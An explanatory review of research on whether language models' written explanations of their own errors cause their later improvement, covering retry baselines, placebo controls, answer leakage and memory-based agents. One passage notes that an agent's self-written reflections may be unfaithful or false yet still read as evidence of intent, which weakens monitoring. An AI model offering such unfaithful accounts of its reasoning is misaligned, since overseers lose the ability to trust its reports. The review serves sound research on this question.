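# Do a language model's explanations of its own errors cause its later improvement?

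## What a model's explanation of its own error is supposed to do

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers use these models to answer questions, write code and operate software, and some of the output is wrong. Since 2023, a common remedy has been to have the model write down why an output was wrong, then either let it try again with that text in view or train the model using it. This report calls such a text an error explanation, and papers also call it a reflection, critique, rationale or feedback. It is self-written if it comes from the same model whose later behaviour the researchers measure, rather than from a stronger model, a person or a test program.

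Models often do better on a second attempt after explaining their errors, but it is harder than it looks to determine whether the content of the explanation causes the improvement.

### One failure, explained and retried

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example from ALFWorld, a collection of text-only household tasks. The model had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searched the drawers and then reached desk 1, where the list of objects included a mug and a lamp. It took the mug, then tried to go to desk 1, where it already was. It was told that nothing happened, and went to desk 2. Desk 2 had no lamp, but the model recorded one in its running notes and tried twice to use it, without effect. The run ended with the verdict "Fail", where a verdict is only the information that an attempt succeeded or failed, with no reason given.

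The model then wrote an explanation that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It added that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would start there next time. With this explanation in its prompt, the model completed the second attempt in three commands by going to desk 1, taking the mug and switching on the lamp.

The loop consists of an attempt, a verdict, a written explanation and a new attempt. Here the second attempt kept the order that the explanation had blamed, mug first and lamp second, even though the sequence looks like learning from a mistake. The explanation plausibly helped by giving a location, "desk 1", but Shinn and colleagues' caption for the example repeats the model's diagnosis about the order. One pair of runs also can't show whether the model would have succeeded without the explanation, given a fresh start and a luckier route round the room.

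### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Reflexion, the method behind this example, has three roles. An actor produces the actions or the answer, an evaluator scores the result, and a language model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write an explanation. The explanation goes into a small memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor sees on its next attempt. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) do not change. The evaluator depends on the task. In ALFWorld, it is a hand-written rule that flags loops and overlong runs; in question answering, it compares the answer with a reference answer; and in programming, it runs tests that the model wrote. Shinn and colleagues report 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks solved over twelve rounds, and 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 answering once.

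In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it for up to four rounds, with no training and no outside verdict on the draft. The model therefore has to detect whether anything is wrong as well as explain what. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs beat single drafts by about 20 points on average. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's comment on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five points, which suggests that some of the benefit of these loops comes from knowing that there is an error at all.

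### Two routes from the text to later behaviour

Both methods use the context route, in which the explanation is included in the prompt for a later attempt and the weights don't change. The explanation no longer has any influence once it is deleted from the prompt. In the weight route, the explanation is used in training, and researchers measure its influence after removing it.

Training here means one of three procedures. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples to make similar outputs more likely. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of the same model with extra text in its prompt. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

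A single loop can use several of these. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task, receives feedback from the environment, writes an explanation, and tries again with the explanation in view. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on both attempts and on the explanation. Finally, a distillation step trains the model to produce the successful second attempt from the task alone. The explanation is neither input nor target in this last step, so it can matter there only through the attempt it helped to produce. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 0.87 on the puzzle game Sokoban, against 0.06 with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the first method also adds textual feedback, guided second attempts and the distillation step, so the explanation may not account for the whole gap.

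*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which the model fails at a task, writes an explanation of its error and retries. If the retry succeeds, training rewards only the tokens of the explanation. This is meant to make the model better at writing useful explanations in general, rather than have it memorise the answer.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes most directly. After a failure, its agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a shell) examines its own run, turns the lesson into at most 24 short instruction-and-response examples, and trains a small add-on to the weights, about 0.02% of the model's size. On GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that call for web search and file handling, success rose from 38.8% to 55.8%, which is 10.3 points higher than with reflections placed in the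 prompt. The full system did better, but this doesn't isolate the effect of storing the lesson in weights. The add-on learns from worked examples as well as from the lesson behind them. Seven of the 28 extra successes also didn't depend on a lesson stored in weights, because they came from a final attempt with the add-on unloaded and a prompt saying that an earlier attempt had failed.

### What else could have produced the improvement

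The simplest alternative explanation for a model's improvement is chance. Models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Loops of this kind rerun only the failed tasks, so the starting score on those tasks is zero and any success looks like progress. The right comparison is a plain retry, which carries over no text from the failed attempt. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao et al., 2026) gave Reflexion and plain retry the same number of attempts, and Reflexion did better in only four of six settings.

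In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which the obvious answers are wrong. The models then replaced the questions that had broken the rules, with or without self-written advice. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the replacements that failed did so in the same way as the original, against about 75% expected by chance, and a bare request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as keywords or instructions. Explanations had a small edge, worth roughly one more valid question. Weatherhead and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the second attempt. However, the bare request also told the models that the earlier questions had failed, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of that feedback.

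Telling a model that its answer was wrong can help it a lot, even without an explanation. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave GPT-4 a thousand multiple-choice questions, and it missed 214. It corrected 41 of them when told only that its answer was wrong, and 90 when it had its own written explanation of the mistake. They had set the model to pick its most probable output every time, so an unchanged prompt should mostly have reproduced the same wrong answers. The 41 corrections are therefore probably due almost entirely to telling the model it was wrong. Renze and Guven suggest that the model may reason more carefully on the second pass or may fall back on its next most likely answer, but they don't determine which.

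Telling a model that it failed can also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely six small models, of at most 1.7 billion parameters, were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. The error message came from the software that ran the call, not from the model. The call had a probability of 0.06 among four candidate actions before it failed, and 0.54 once the transcript contained the call and its error message. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the failed call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Larger models may well behave differently, but the result shows that leaving a failed attempt in the prompt has an effect separate from that of saying it failed.

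Adding an explanation to the prompt might also affect the model's performance regardless of what the explanation says. A paragraph headed as advice makes the prompt longer and changes its format, and either change might alter how the model approaches the task. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced agents' summaries of past experience with irrelevant text or strings of symbols and often saw little change in performance.

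An explanation also tends to restate the task. One quoted in *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models with reflections, includes the fact that the base of a geometric figure lies along the x-axis and has length 4. That fact is useful, but a model could write it without diagnosing an error. A poor first prompt creates a similar problem. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call a test unfair if the first attempt lacks information that the correction step can use. The correction step may then only supply what the first prompt left out.

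Last, an explanation may help because it contains all or part of the correct solution, which is called answer leakage. Madaan and colleagues show a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model's comment diagnoses the loop as slow, but it also gives the solution, the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revised program returns that formula. Renze and Guven's explanations could also leak the answer, because the model wrote them with the correct answer in view. Renze and Guven blacked out the answer's letter and wording, but acknowledge that indirect hints remained. Text that could contain more of the solution helped more. Of the 214 missed questions, the model recovered 139 with a step-by-step solution it had written, redacted in the same way, and 185 with an unredacted set of notes.

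### Splitting the improvement into parts

Four versions of the second attempt are enough to separate several of these causes. Take a set of failed tasks and rerun every one of them under four conditions:

- R is the success rate on plain retry.
- V is the success rate when the prompt adds only the verdict.
- P is the success rate with a placebo explanation, a text that has the form of an error explanation but no content relevant to the error at hand.
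- E is the success rate with the real explanation.

The usual placebo is a mismatched explanation, a real one written for a different task. *SRPO* pairs the geometry problem above with an explanation from number theory that recommends arithmetic with remainders after division by 7. This is sound advice for the problem it came from.

The total benefit over plain retry then splits into three steps:

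$$E - R = (V - R) + (P - V) + (E - P)$$

The first term is the verdict effect. The second is the form effect, which is what a text of this form adds regardless of its content. The third is the content effect, which is what the real explanation adds over the placebo.

In an invented example, a model tries 1,000 tasks and solves 600. The 400 failures go through all four conditions in two experiments.

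| Second attempt (invented numbers) | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry, R | 30% | 30% |
| Verdict only, V | 35% | 35% |
| Placebo explanation, P | 45% | 37% |
| Real explanation, E | 45% | 45% |
| Verdict effect, V − R | 5 points | 5 points |
| Form effect, P − V | 10 points | 2 points |
| Content effect, E − P | 0 points | 8 points |

In both experiments, the real explanation rescues 180 of the 400 failures, and overall success rises from 60% to 78%. Someone who compares only the first attempts with the final score will credit the explanations with all 18 points, but plain retry alone would have reached 72%. Explanations rescue 60 more tasks than plain retry in both A and B. A and B can be distinguished only by comparing the real explanation with the placebo, an explanation of some other failure. In A, the placebo would have done exactly as well, so what the model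 wrote about its own mistakes made no difference to its score.

The equation always holds because V and P cancel out, but its terms can be misread if the four conditions differ in anything other than what they are meant to test. They have to match in whether the failed attempt stays in the prompt (Gumaan's result is a reason for caution here) and in how much text the model may generate. With 400 tasks per condition and rates near 45%, the difference between two independent conditions has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a measured content effect of zero would not rule out a modest real one. Running the same tasks in every condition narrows the margin somewhat.

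A placebo can also be worse than nothing. When Kansal and colleagues deliberately loaded an add-on trained on an unrelated failure, the agent recovered 9.6% of its failed tasks, fewer than with plain retry and far below the 27.7% of the full system. If we subtract 9.6% from 27.7%, part of the apparent content effect is the harm done by the wrong lesson. This is a good reason to report all four rates and not just E − P.

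The main limitation is that the content effect covers everything specific to the task. Replacing the real explanation with a mismatched one removes a restated requirement, a leaked piece of the solution and a correct diagnosis all at once. A positive content effect therefore shows that what the text says matters, but not that the diagnosis is the part that matters. In the mug example, an edited explanation that kept "desk 1" but dropped the remark about the order would test whether the diagnosis matters.

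The same comparison can test whether explanations improve a model by changing its weights. One model trains with real explanations, another with placebos, and a third with none. All three are then tested with no explanation in the prompt.

Renze and Guven's experiment includes V, E and something close to R, but not P. The 49-question gap between the verdict and the explanation therefore combines the effects of form and content, and we can't tell how much each contributes.

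### Changing behaviour, improving it, and being true

People who say that a model's explanations "work" may mean any of three things.

A model's explanation of its own error may be meant to change what the model does next. Zhao and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for roughly this property, which can be tested by changing the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. An explanation is decorative if someone could change or remove its content without changing the model's later behaviour.

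An explanation can change a model's behaviour without improving it. Bai and colleagues show two runs in an online shopping simulation that share the same failed first attempt. In one, the model carried forward its own explanation of the failure and was still failing on the sixth attempt. In the other, it simply retried, chose a different product and succeeded on the second attempt. The explanation seems to have strongly influenced the first run, but for the worse.

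Or they may mean that the explanation correctly says why the attempt failed. This property is separate from the other two, since a correct diagnosis in the prompt can have no effect, and a false explanation can be a strong cause of success if it happens to send the model to the right place. Half-right explanations may even be worse than wrong ones. In *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reflections, a fully correct diagnosis was associated with avoiding the failure later, but finding the right step without the right reason was associated with avoiding it less often.

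Training doesn't obviously make the three coincide. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* gives an explanation a reward when the retry succeeds, and Shi and colleagues likewise score each explanation by the result of the second attempt. Neither method checks whether the diagnosis is correct, so training reinforces true explanations only to the extent that they work better than false ones. An explanation that simply leaked the answer would earn the same reward.

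This matters to anyone who reads such explanations to find out what a model has learned. Shinn and colleagues suggested in 2023 that reflections "could be monitored to ensure proper intent" before an agent uses a tool. Kansal and colleagues, whose own method stores lessons in weights, say an advantage of written lessons is that people can read them. But reading a lesson helps predict the model's future behaviour only if the content affects that behaviour, and helps explain the past error only if the content is true. Someone who believed the mug explanation would expect the model to look for the lamp first in the next room, but on its next attempt the model took the mug first.

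## Removing the explanation and letting the model try again

The most direct test of whether an error explanation helps is to remove it. Researchers let a model retry its failed tasks with and without the explanation. The difference between the two success rates is E − R, the total benefit over plain retry.

The model needs the same number of attempts with and without the explanation, because extra attempts alone can raise its score a lot. Bai and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-4o mini on HotPotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles. It answered 36% correctly on the first attempt and 50% within five, with no text carried between attempts. The choice of comparison can even reverse the conclusion about whether a method helps. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested four kinds of retry on small coding models. Self-written diagnoses raised the share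 of problems solved by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 56.6% to 68.8%, but the same number of fresh attempts raised it to 74.9%. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were about level.

### Early comparisons

Early reports on self-correction often compared a loop of several attempts with a single answer, and some used the correct answer to decide when to stop the loop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran such loops with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model answered, reviewed its answer in writing, and answered again. When the researchers stopped the loop at the first correct answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy on that test fell to 38.1% after one review, and GPT-4's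 accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two.

A loop that stops at the correct answer never changes an answer that was right to begin with, so its score cannot fall. Without that stopping rule, the models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. On these tasks, with those 2023 models, it was better to skip the written review and keep the first answer. *ReAPO* (2026), a paper on training models with retries, points out that on multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong can narrow the remaining options without any improvement in reasoning.

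Huang and colleagues also compared mutual criticism with majority voting, using nine responses for each. When several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers over two rounds, they reached 83.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

When a model's program fails, the model can explain and repair it or write a new one. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches using the same total number of programs for each, counting both first drafts and repairs. On a set of programming puzzles, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with repair as it did by writing only new programs when it wrote ten drafts and repaired each failure once. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each up to ten times, it did 0.97 times as well. GPT-3.5 with repair mostly matched or did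 worse than writing only new programs. So a self-written explanation helped about as much as another draft, and it worked best when the model had varied drafts to repair.

Olausson and colleagues then changed who wrote the explanation. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with explanations from human programmers. The researchers judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human ones. Better explanations from outside can therefore help a lot even where the model's own add little. The human explanations almost never included code, but some recommended a different approach to the whole problem, which gave the model part of the solution as well as a diagnosis of the error.

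Potamitis (2025) similarly found in *Are Retrials All You Need?* that simply retrying after a wrong answer often beat more elaborate reasoning methods.

Even with an equal number of attempts, the comparison can be unfair, because plain retry can only help if the output varies. Verma had to sample more freely to stop the coding models from returning identical programs. *ContraPrompt* (2026) presents a method for learning from pairs of failed and successful attempts. It uses a high temperature (the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable token) because retries at lower temperatures tended to repeat the same failed reasoning. At low temperature, plain retry is a weak baseline, and an explanation may outperform it merely by changing the prompt.

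### Six attempts with and without reflections

*VRL-Bench* is the fullest removal experiment of this kind. It uses three lightweight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and GLM-4.7-FlashX, with extended reasoning switched off. The models worked on short web-page tasks from MiniWoB, such as logging in or booking a flight, with ten cases from each of 64 task families. They also worked on 100 shopping requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They had up to six attempts at each case or request and stopped at the first success.

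For each case, all conditions shared the same first attempt and diverged only if it failed. Every new attempt began from a reset environment. Under Reflexion, the model could see all its earlier explanations.

| Tasks | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
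| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to +12) |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to +4) |

The strongest evidence that self-written explanations help comes from GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop. The shared first attempt left 72 requests unfilled. Plain retry then filled 11 of them, and Reflexion filled 27. Bai and colleagues made 18 such comparisons, including some with two other methods of carrying text from one attempt to the next, and this gain remains statistically significant after correcting for that many tests.

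The evidence for harm is weaker. GLM-4.7-FlashX dropped from 50% to 46% on WebShop, but the interval (−12 to +4) includes a modest gain. The clearest losses came from an adaptation of Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites a running sheet of notes after each failure. It lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's result on WebShop by 11 points (−19 to −3), though even this wouldn't be significant after the correction. An adaptation of ACE, in which the model adds entries to a growing playbook, beat plain retry in five of six settings and gained 14 points (+7 to +22) with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebShop.

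The table does support the conclusion that the effect depends on the model. On WebShop, the intervals for GPT-5.4 nano and GLM-4.7-FlashX don't overlap, although both models followed the same procedure on the same requests. Averaging the results across models would hide this difference.

The two task sets also differ in whether a retry repeats the same problem. Each new MiniWoB attempt uses a fresh case from the same family, so an explanation has to apply to new details and can't simply name the answer. WebShop repeats the same request, so an explanation can record which product failed. The two models that benefited gained more on WebShop. Such records may explain part of the difference, but the models also had many more failures to fix there.

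Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts and the maximum length of each, but not the amount of text. With Reflexion, GPT-5.4 nano used about 78,500 tokens per WebShop request, against 21,700 with plain retry. It also averaged about 6.2 searches and clicks per attempt with reflections and 3.6 without (total steps divided by attempts). The other two models also made longer attempts with reflections, including GLM-4.7-FlashX, which succeeded less often. So the reflections apparently made the agents shop for longer before buying. They may have contained useful leads, or any paragraph about a past failure may prompt a longer search.

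A record of failure can also keep an agent stuck. In one WebShop case, GPT-5.4 nano bought a kosher sea salt that didn't fully match the request, then bought the same salt on all five remaining attempts with its reflections in view. Bai and colleagues selected this case for that pattern, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. In another case, which they chose without regard to the outcome, Reflexion succeeded on the third attempt and plain retry failed all six times.

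To address this, their own method, VEX², has the model list alternative plans after a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. It beat plain retry in all six settings, by between 1.6 and 17 points, and four of the six intervals lay entirely above zero. Having the model write something after a failure can therefore improve on plain retry fairly reliably, at least with these models. But a list of alternatives can be useful without a correct diagnosis, and much of the gain might come from the model being prompted to try something else.

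### Withholding the reflections at random

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw explanations of its failures. They used GPT-4o mini and allowed six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks and five at each of 100 HotPotQA questions. In three conditions, a self-reflection model wrote an explanation after every failure, and a random draw before each new attempt determined whether the agent saw the accumulated explanations. Of the other two conditions, one always showed the explanations and one never did.

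| Chance of withholding the reflections | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, final success | 49% | 45% | 49% | 46% | 50% |
| ALFWorld, final success | 76.1% | 81.3% | 77.6% | 76.1% | 74.6% |

Success does not fall steadily from left to right, as it should if every showing of a reflection helped. But the results are too noisy to conclude from the 81.3% that agents do best when shown their reflections only some of the time. The gap between 81.3% and the 76.1% for full replay has an interval from −3.7 to +14.2 points. On HotPotQA, full replay scored one point lower than no replay, with an interval from −5 to +3 for the difference.

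In the ALFWorld experiment, reflections mostly made success come sooner. After three attempts, the agent that always saw its reflections had solved 76.1% of tasks, and the agent that never saw them had solved 67.2%. Over the next three attempts, the first agent solved no more tasks, while the second reached 74.6%. The gap therefore shrank from about nine percentage points to one and a half. This may explain some disagreements in the literature, since papers differ widely in how many attempts they allow.

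The random draw also shows that seeing the reflections made the agent less likely to repeat an earlier failed attempt action for action. On ALFWorld, 37.6% of later attempts were exact repeats when the agent couldn't see the reflections, compared with 10.9% when it could. On HotPotQA, the rates were 20.0% and 4.9%. None of the 461 exact repeats across all conditions succeeded, but attempts that weren't repeats still succeeded only 19.5% of the time on ALFWorld and 6.0% on HotPotQA.

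These repeats make plain retry look worse than it needs to. They wasted more than a third of the ALFWorld attempts without reflections, and a higher temperature or a bare instruction to act differently might have saved some of those attempts. Some of the benefit of reflections may have come only from getting the model to act differently.

Bai and colleagues also note that full replay solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that the no-replay condition missed, while the no-replay condition solved 13 that full replay missed. They take this as a sign of a trade-off between using past experience and exploring. That is plausible, but two runs of the same condition would also differ by chance, and without repeated runs it's hard to know how much of the difference here is due to chance.

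### Text that contains more of the answer

An older experiment, Renze and Guven's test of GPT-4, varied how much information the self-written text contained. Of the 214 questions the model had missed, it recovered 41 with the verdict alone and 90 with an explanation. Other kinds of text had smaller effects than the explanation, with 46 questions recovered using keywords naming the type of error, 54 using general advice, and 63 using a list of instructions. So the kinds of reflection with the least information about the particular question added little to the verdict.

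The verdict alone helped GPT-4 less than it might seem, since 41 out of 214 is only 19%. Ruling out the wrong option and guessing among the rest would succeed a quarter to a third of the time on questions with four or five options. GPT-4 may have fallen short of this because the sample prompt for the second attempt doesn't repeat its first choice.

The step up to 90 is harder to interpret, because the model could see the correct answer when it wrote its explanations. The redaction was a find-and-replace, which removes the answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. The example problem in Renze and Guven's prompt is to multiply the number of letters in "Ames" by the number in "Iowa". The sample solution counts four letters in each and gives the product of 4*4 as 16. If "16" were blanked out, a reader could still easily calculate it from 4*4.

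Explanations leak less of the correct answer than full solutions do, but in the same way. A model that knows the right answer will tend to explain why another answer is wrong by describing how the two differ. GPT-4's scores on 100 logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test fit this account. It got 33% at first, 45% after being told which answers were wrong, 53% after an explanation, 76% after a redacted solution and 92% with nothing redacted.

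The results differ by model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.3% with the verdict, 81.2% with an explanation, 81.8% with a redacted solution and 97.2% with the unredacted text, so only seeing the answer made much difference. An explanation helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its score from 68.6% with the verdict to 80.2%.

Renze and Guven report a statistically significant improvement for every kind of reflection in all nine models they tested. However, the models retried only the questions they had missed, so no score could go down. The significance test also compared each new score with the original score, instead of with the score models got when told only that their answer was wrong.

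### Models that reflect without an instruction

Removing the instruction to reflect doesn't always stop a model from reflecting. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 110 fluid-dynamics problems. The model read a description of each problem in ordinary language, wrote the input files and ran the simulation software. It solved 106 problems both with and without an added instruction to reflect on its files before running the software.

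This is fairly weak evidence that reflection is useless, because only four problems remained unsolved and the instruction had almost no room to help. The reflection also came before the solver had run, so it was a check on work in progress rather than an explanation of a known failure.

Both versions of the agent could read the software's error logs and run its tools up to ten times per problem. Most problems need at least two runs, one to build the grid and one to solve the equations. The agent had solved 71.8% of the problems by the second run and 96.4% by the tenth. Shi and Zhang suggest that the model already reviews its work without being asked. If they are right, both versions reflected, and their experiment tested only the effect of asking the model to do so.

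The same problem affects any agent that keeps its failed attempt in context and reasons at length before trying again, because it can explain the error unprompted. Retrying from scratch avoids this because the context contains no failed attempt to explain.

### Worked examples with and without explanations

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, removed explanations from worked examples instead of from a retry. Each prompt contained eight solved mathematics problems, followed by a new one for the model to solve. In one condition, each example included a question, a wrong solution, an explanation of the mistake and a correct solution. The other condition omitted only the explanation. The models being tested wrote none of this text. Older Llama models supplied the wrong solutions, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

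One example asks for the calories in a box that holds four bags of 20 cookies, with 20 calories per cookie. The wrong solution finds 400 calories per bag and divides by four. The correct one multiplies 80 cookies by 20 and gets 1,600. The explanation is that the wrong solution divided where it should have multiplied, but anyone can see that by comparing the two solutions.

The experiment covered seven models and four mathematics datasets. The models solved new problems, corrected wrong solutions, and judged whether whole solutions were right. On one dataset they also judged individual steps. Prompts without explanations did better in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. On average, they scored 1.9 points higher for solving problems, 2.2 for correcting solutions and 6.2 for judging them.

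Models did score higher with explanations in some settings. Command R scored 64.1 with them and 60.3 without when it judged solutions from ASDiv, a set of varied school problems. When judging single steps from PRM800K, a set of competition problems, Command R+ Refresh scored 51.7 with explanations and 47.8 without, and Command R Refresh scored 55.9 with and 53.7 without. These settings are the minority, and with so many comparisons, some would favour explanations by chance.

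Alazraki and colleagues also tested a third condition, in which prompts contained only questions and correct solutions. Prompts with wrong solutions and explanations did better than these by 2.1 points at correcting solutions and by 3.2 points at judging steps. From those two conditions alone, a researcher would probably have concluded that the explanations helped. But the condition with wrong solutions and no explanations suggests that most of the improvement came from the wrong solutions.

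The models also seemed to work out the explanations for themselves. They wrote explanations when judging new solutions, and human raters scored these from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average score was 1.01 when the prompts included example explanations and 0.98 when they included only the wrong and correct solutions.

It is unclear how far this finding applies to a model explaining its own failure. The examples always included the correct solution, which makes a separate explanation of the mistake largely redundant, but a model that has just failed usually has no correct solution to compare with its own. The finding therefore applies most directly to building prompts and training examples, where correct solutions are available.

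### What goes missing along with the explanation

Removing an explanation measures the combined value of the explanation and everything else removed with it. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of stronger models, shows how much this can include. It asked 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write programs for large optimisation problems by a prescribed method that breaks each problem into parts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never failed, while the other ten models failed 119 times on their first attempts. A single retry with a diagnosis fixed 94 of those failures, and a fresh start fixed 67.

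This is a large advantage for the diagnosis, although it shrank to seven cases after ten attempts on each side. But the model with the diagnosis also had its old program to work from, which the model without it lacked. The diagnosis was also only partly the model's own work, because the model had read the failed program's output and a written assessment by GPT-6 Astra, which judged whether the program followed the prescribed method.

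The judge most often objected that a program had labelled its solution optimal without proving it. Claude Sonnet 5 produced nearly all of these cases. The task's rules require the label "feasible" for a solution without such a proof, so in principle changing one word could satisfy the judge. After the judge rejected a program, the next attempt with a diagnosis succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. Diagnoses worked much less well when a program ran correctly but its solution wasn't good enough. In those cases the model was told only that the result had to improve, and had to find the reason itself.

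This suggests that a good part of the benefit came from the judge's text, which named the fault, rather than the model's own account of it. Cheng and colleagues can't separate the two, because the fresh start omitted the old program, the judge's reasons and the diagnosis together. A third group of retries, with the old program and the judge's reasons but no diagnosis, would show what the model's own explanation added, though separating out the form effect would still require a placebo.

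## Replacing the explanation with irrelevant or meaningless text

Removing an explanation from a prompt also shortens the prompt and removes the explanation's heading and the hint that something went wrong. A placebo explanation replaces only the explanation's content and keeps its place in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues used matched controls of this kind as early as 2022 to study explanations in prompts.

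### Four kinds of replacement

Zhao and colleagues built four replacements for the short lessons that agents keep from earlier tasks. In one example, an agent has to find out why the wife of a Russian grand duke died. Its prompt includes two lessons under a heading with the instruction to use the experience below. One lesson is to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous.

| Replacement | What the agent finds under the heading | What a comparison isolates |
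|---|---|---|
| Empty slot | Nothing | Compared with a prompt that has no heading, the effect of the heading |
| Filler | Rows of asterisks and other symbols | Compared with an empty slot, the effect of extra text of any kind |
| Irrelevant text | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" | Compared with the real lessons, the effect of relevant content |
| Corrupted lessons | The real lessons with some words garbled or missing | Compared with the real lessons, the effect of the damaged details |

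The corrupted lessons are a weak test. In the example, the agent can still read that it should look up an exact name to avoid confusing people with similar names, so an unchanged score wouldn't show that it ignored the advice. The irrelevant text is weak for a different reason, since a remark about art doesn't look much like a lesson. Mismatched explanations, such as those in *SRPO*, look more like real advice, but they can themselves harm performance.

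### Agents that keep lessons from past tasks

The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study save text from earlier tasks, and some of it appears in their prompts for later ones. Their weights don't change. The saved text includes transcripts, which record every step of a successful run, and lessons, which are short summaries a model writes about both successes and failures.

Zhao and colleagues tested four such systems. ExpeL gathers transcripts and lessons before the test begins, Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory during the test, and G-Memory does the same for a team of agents. ReasoningBank stores only lessons. The study covered 13 models and nine environments, including factual questions, competition mathematics, simulated websites and ALFWorld's household tasks.

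Altering the transcripts often lowered success substantially. With GPT-5.2 in G-Memory, shuffling the steps in the agents' self-collected transcripts cut success on ALFWorld from 75.4% to 47.0%. With Qwen3-235B, swapping human-curated transcripts for irrelevant ones cut it from 78.4% to 47.8%. But replacing the lessons with symbols only lowered Qwen3-235B's success from 78.4% to 77.6%, a difference of one task out of 134.

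Transcripts have an advantage over lessons because they show a working sequence of actions for a similar task. Some of the 30.6-point drop may also have occurred because the irrelevant transcripts harmed performance.

In ExpeL, each model writes its own lessons, and altering them also made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with the real lessons, and between 47% and 56% when Zhao and colleagues altered them. They repeated the test with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models solved more tasks and presumably wrote better lessons, but they were no more sensitive to changes in those lessons.

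On some question sets, the memory gave almost no benefit. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its memory intact and 63–65% under every alteration of the transcripts or lessons. On MuSiQue, a similar set, it scored 48% with its memory intact and 43–47% otherwise. The model could apparently answer most of what it got right without help from past tasks, so an unchanged score on these sets is weak evidence of whether a model can use a lesson when it needs one.

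### When lessons are the only memory

In systems that store both transcripts and lessons, the transcripts might overshadow the lessons. ReasoningBank avoids this problem because it stores no transcripts. Each entry in its memory has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. Before each task, the agent receives the three best-matching entries.

Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents, on WebArena, a set of tasks on an online shop, a content management system, a forum and a map service. According to Google Research's post *ReasoningBank*, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash with this memory beat those without it by 8.3% on WebArena. With the same model, Zhao and colleagues found that removing the lessons from the memory lowered success on all four sites. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or symbols, or corrupting them, made little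 difference and sometimes raised success slightly. The results were similar with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro.

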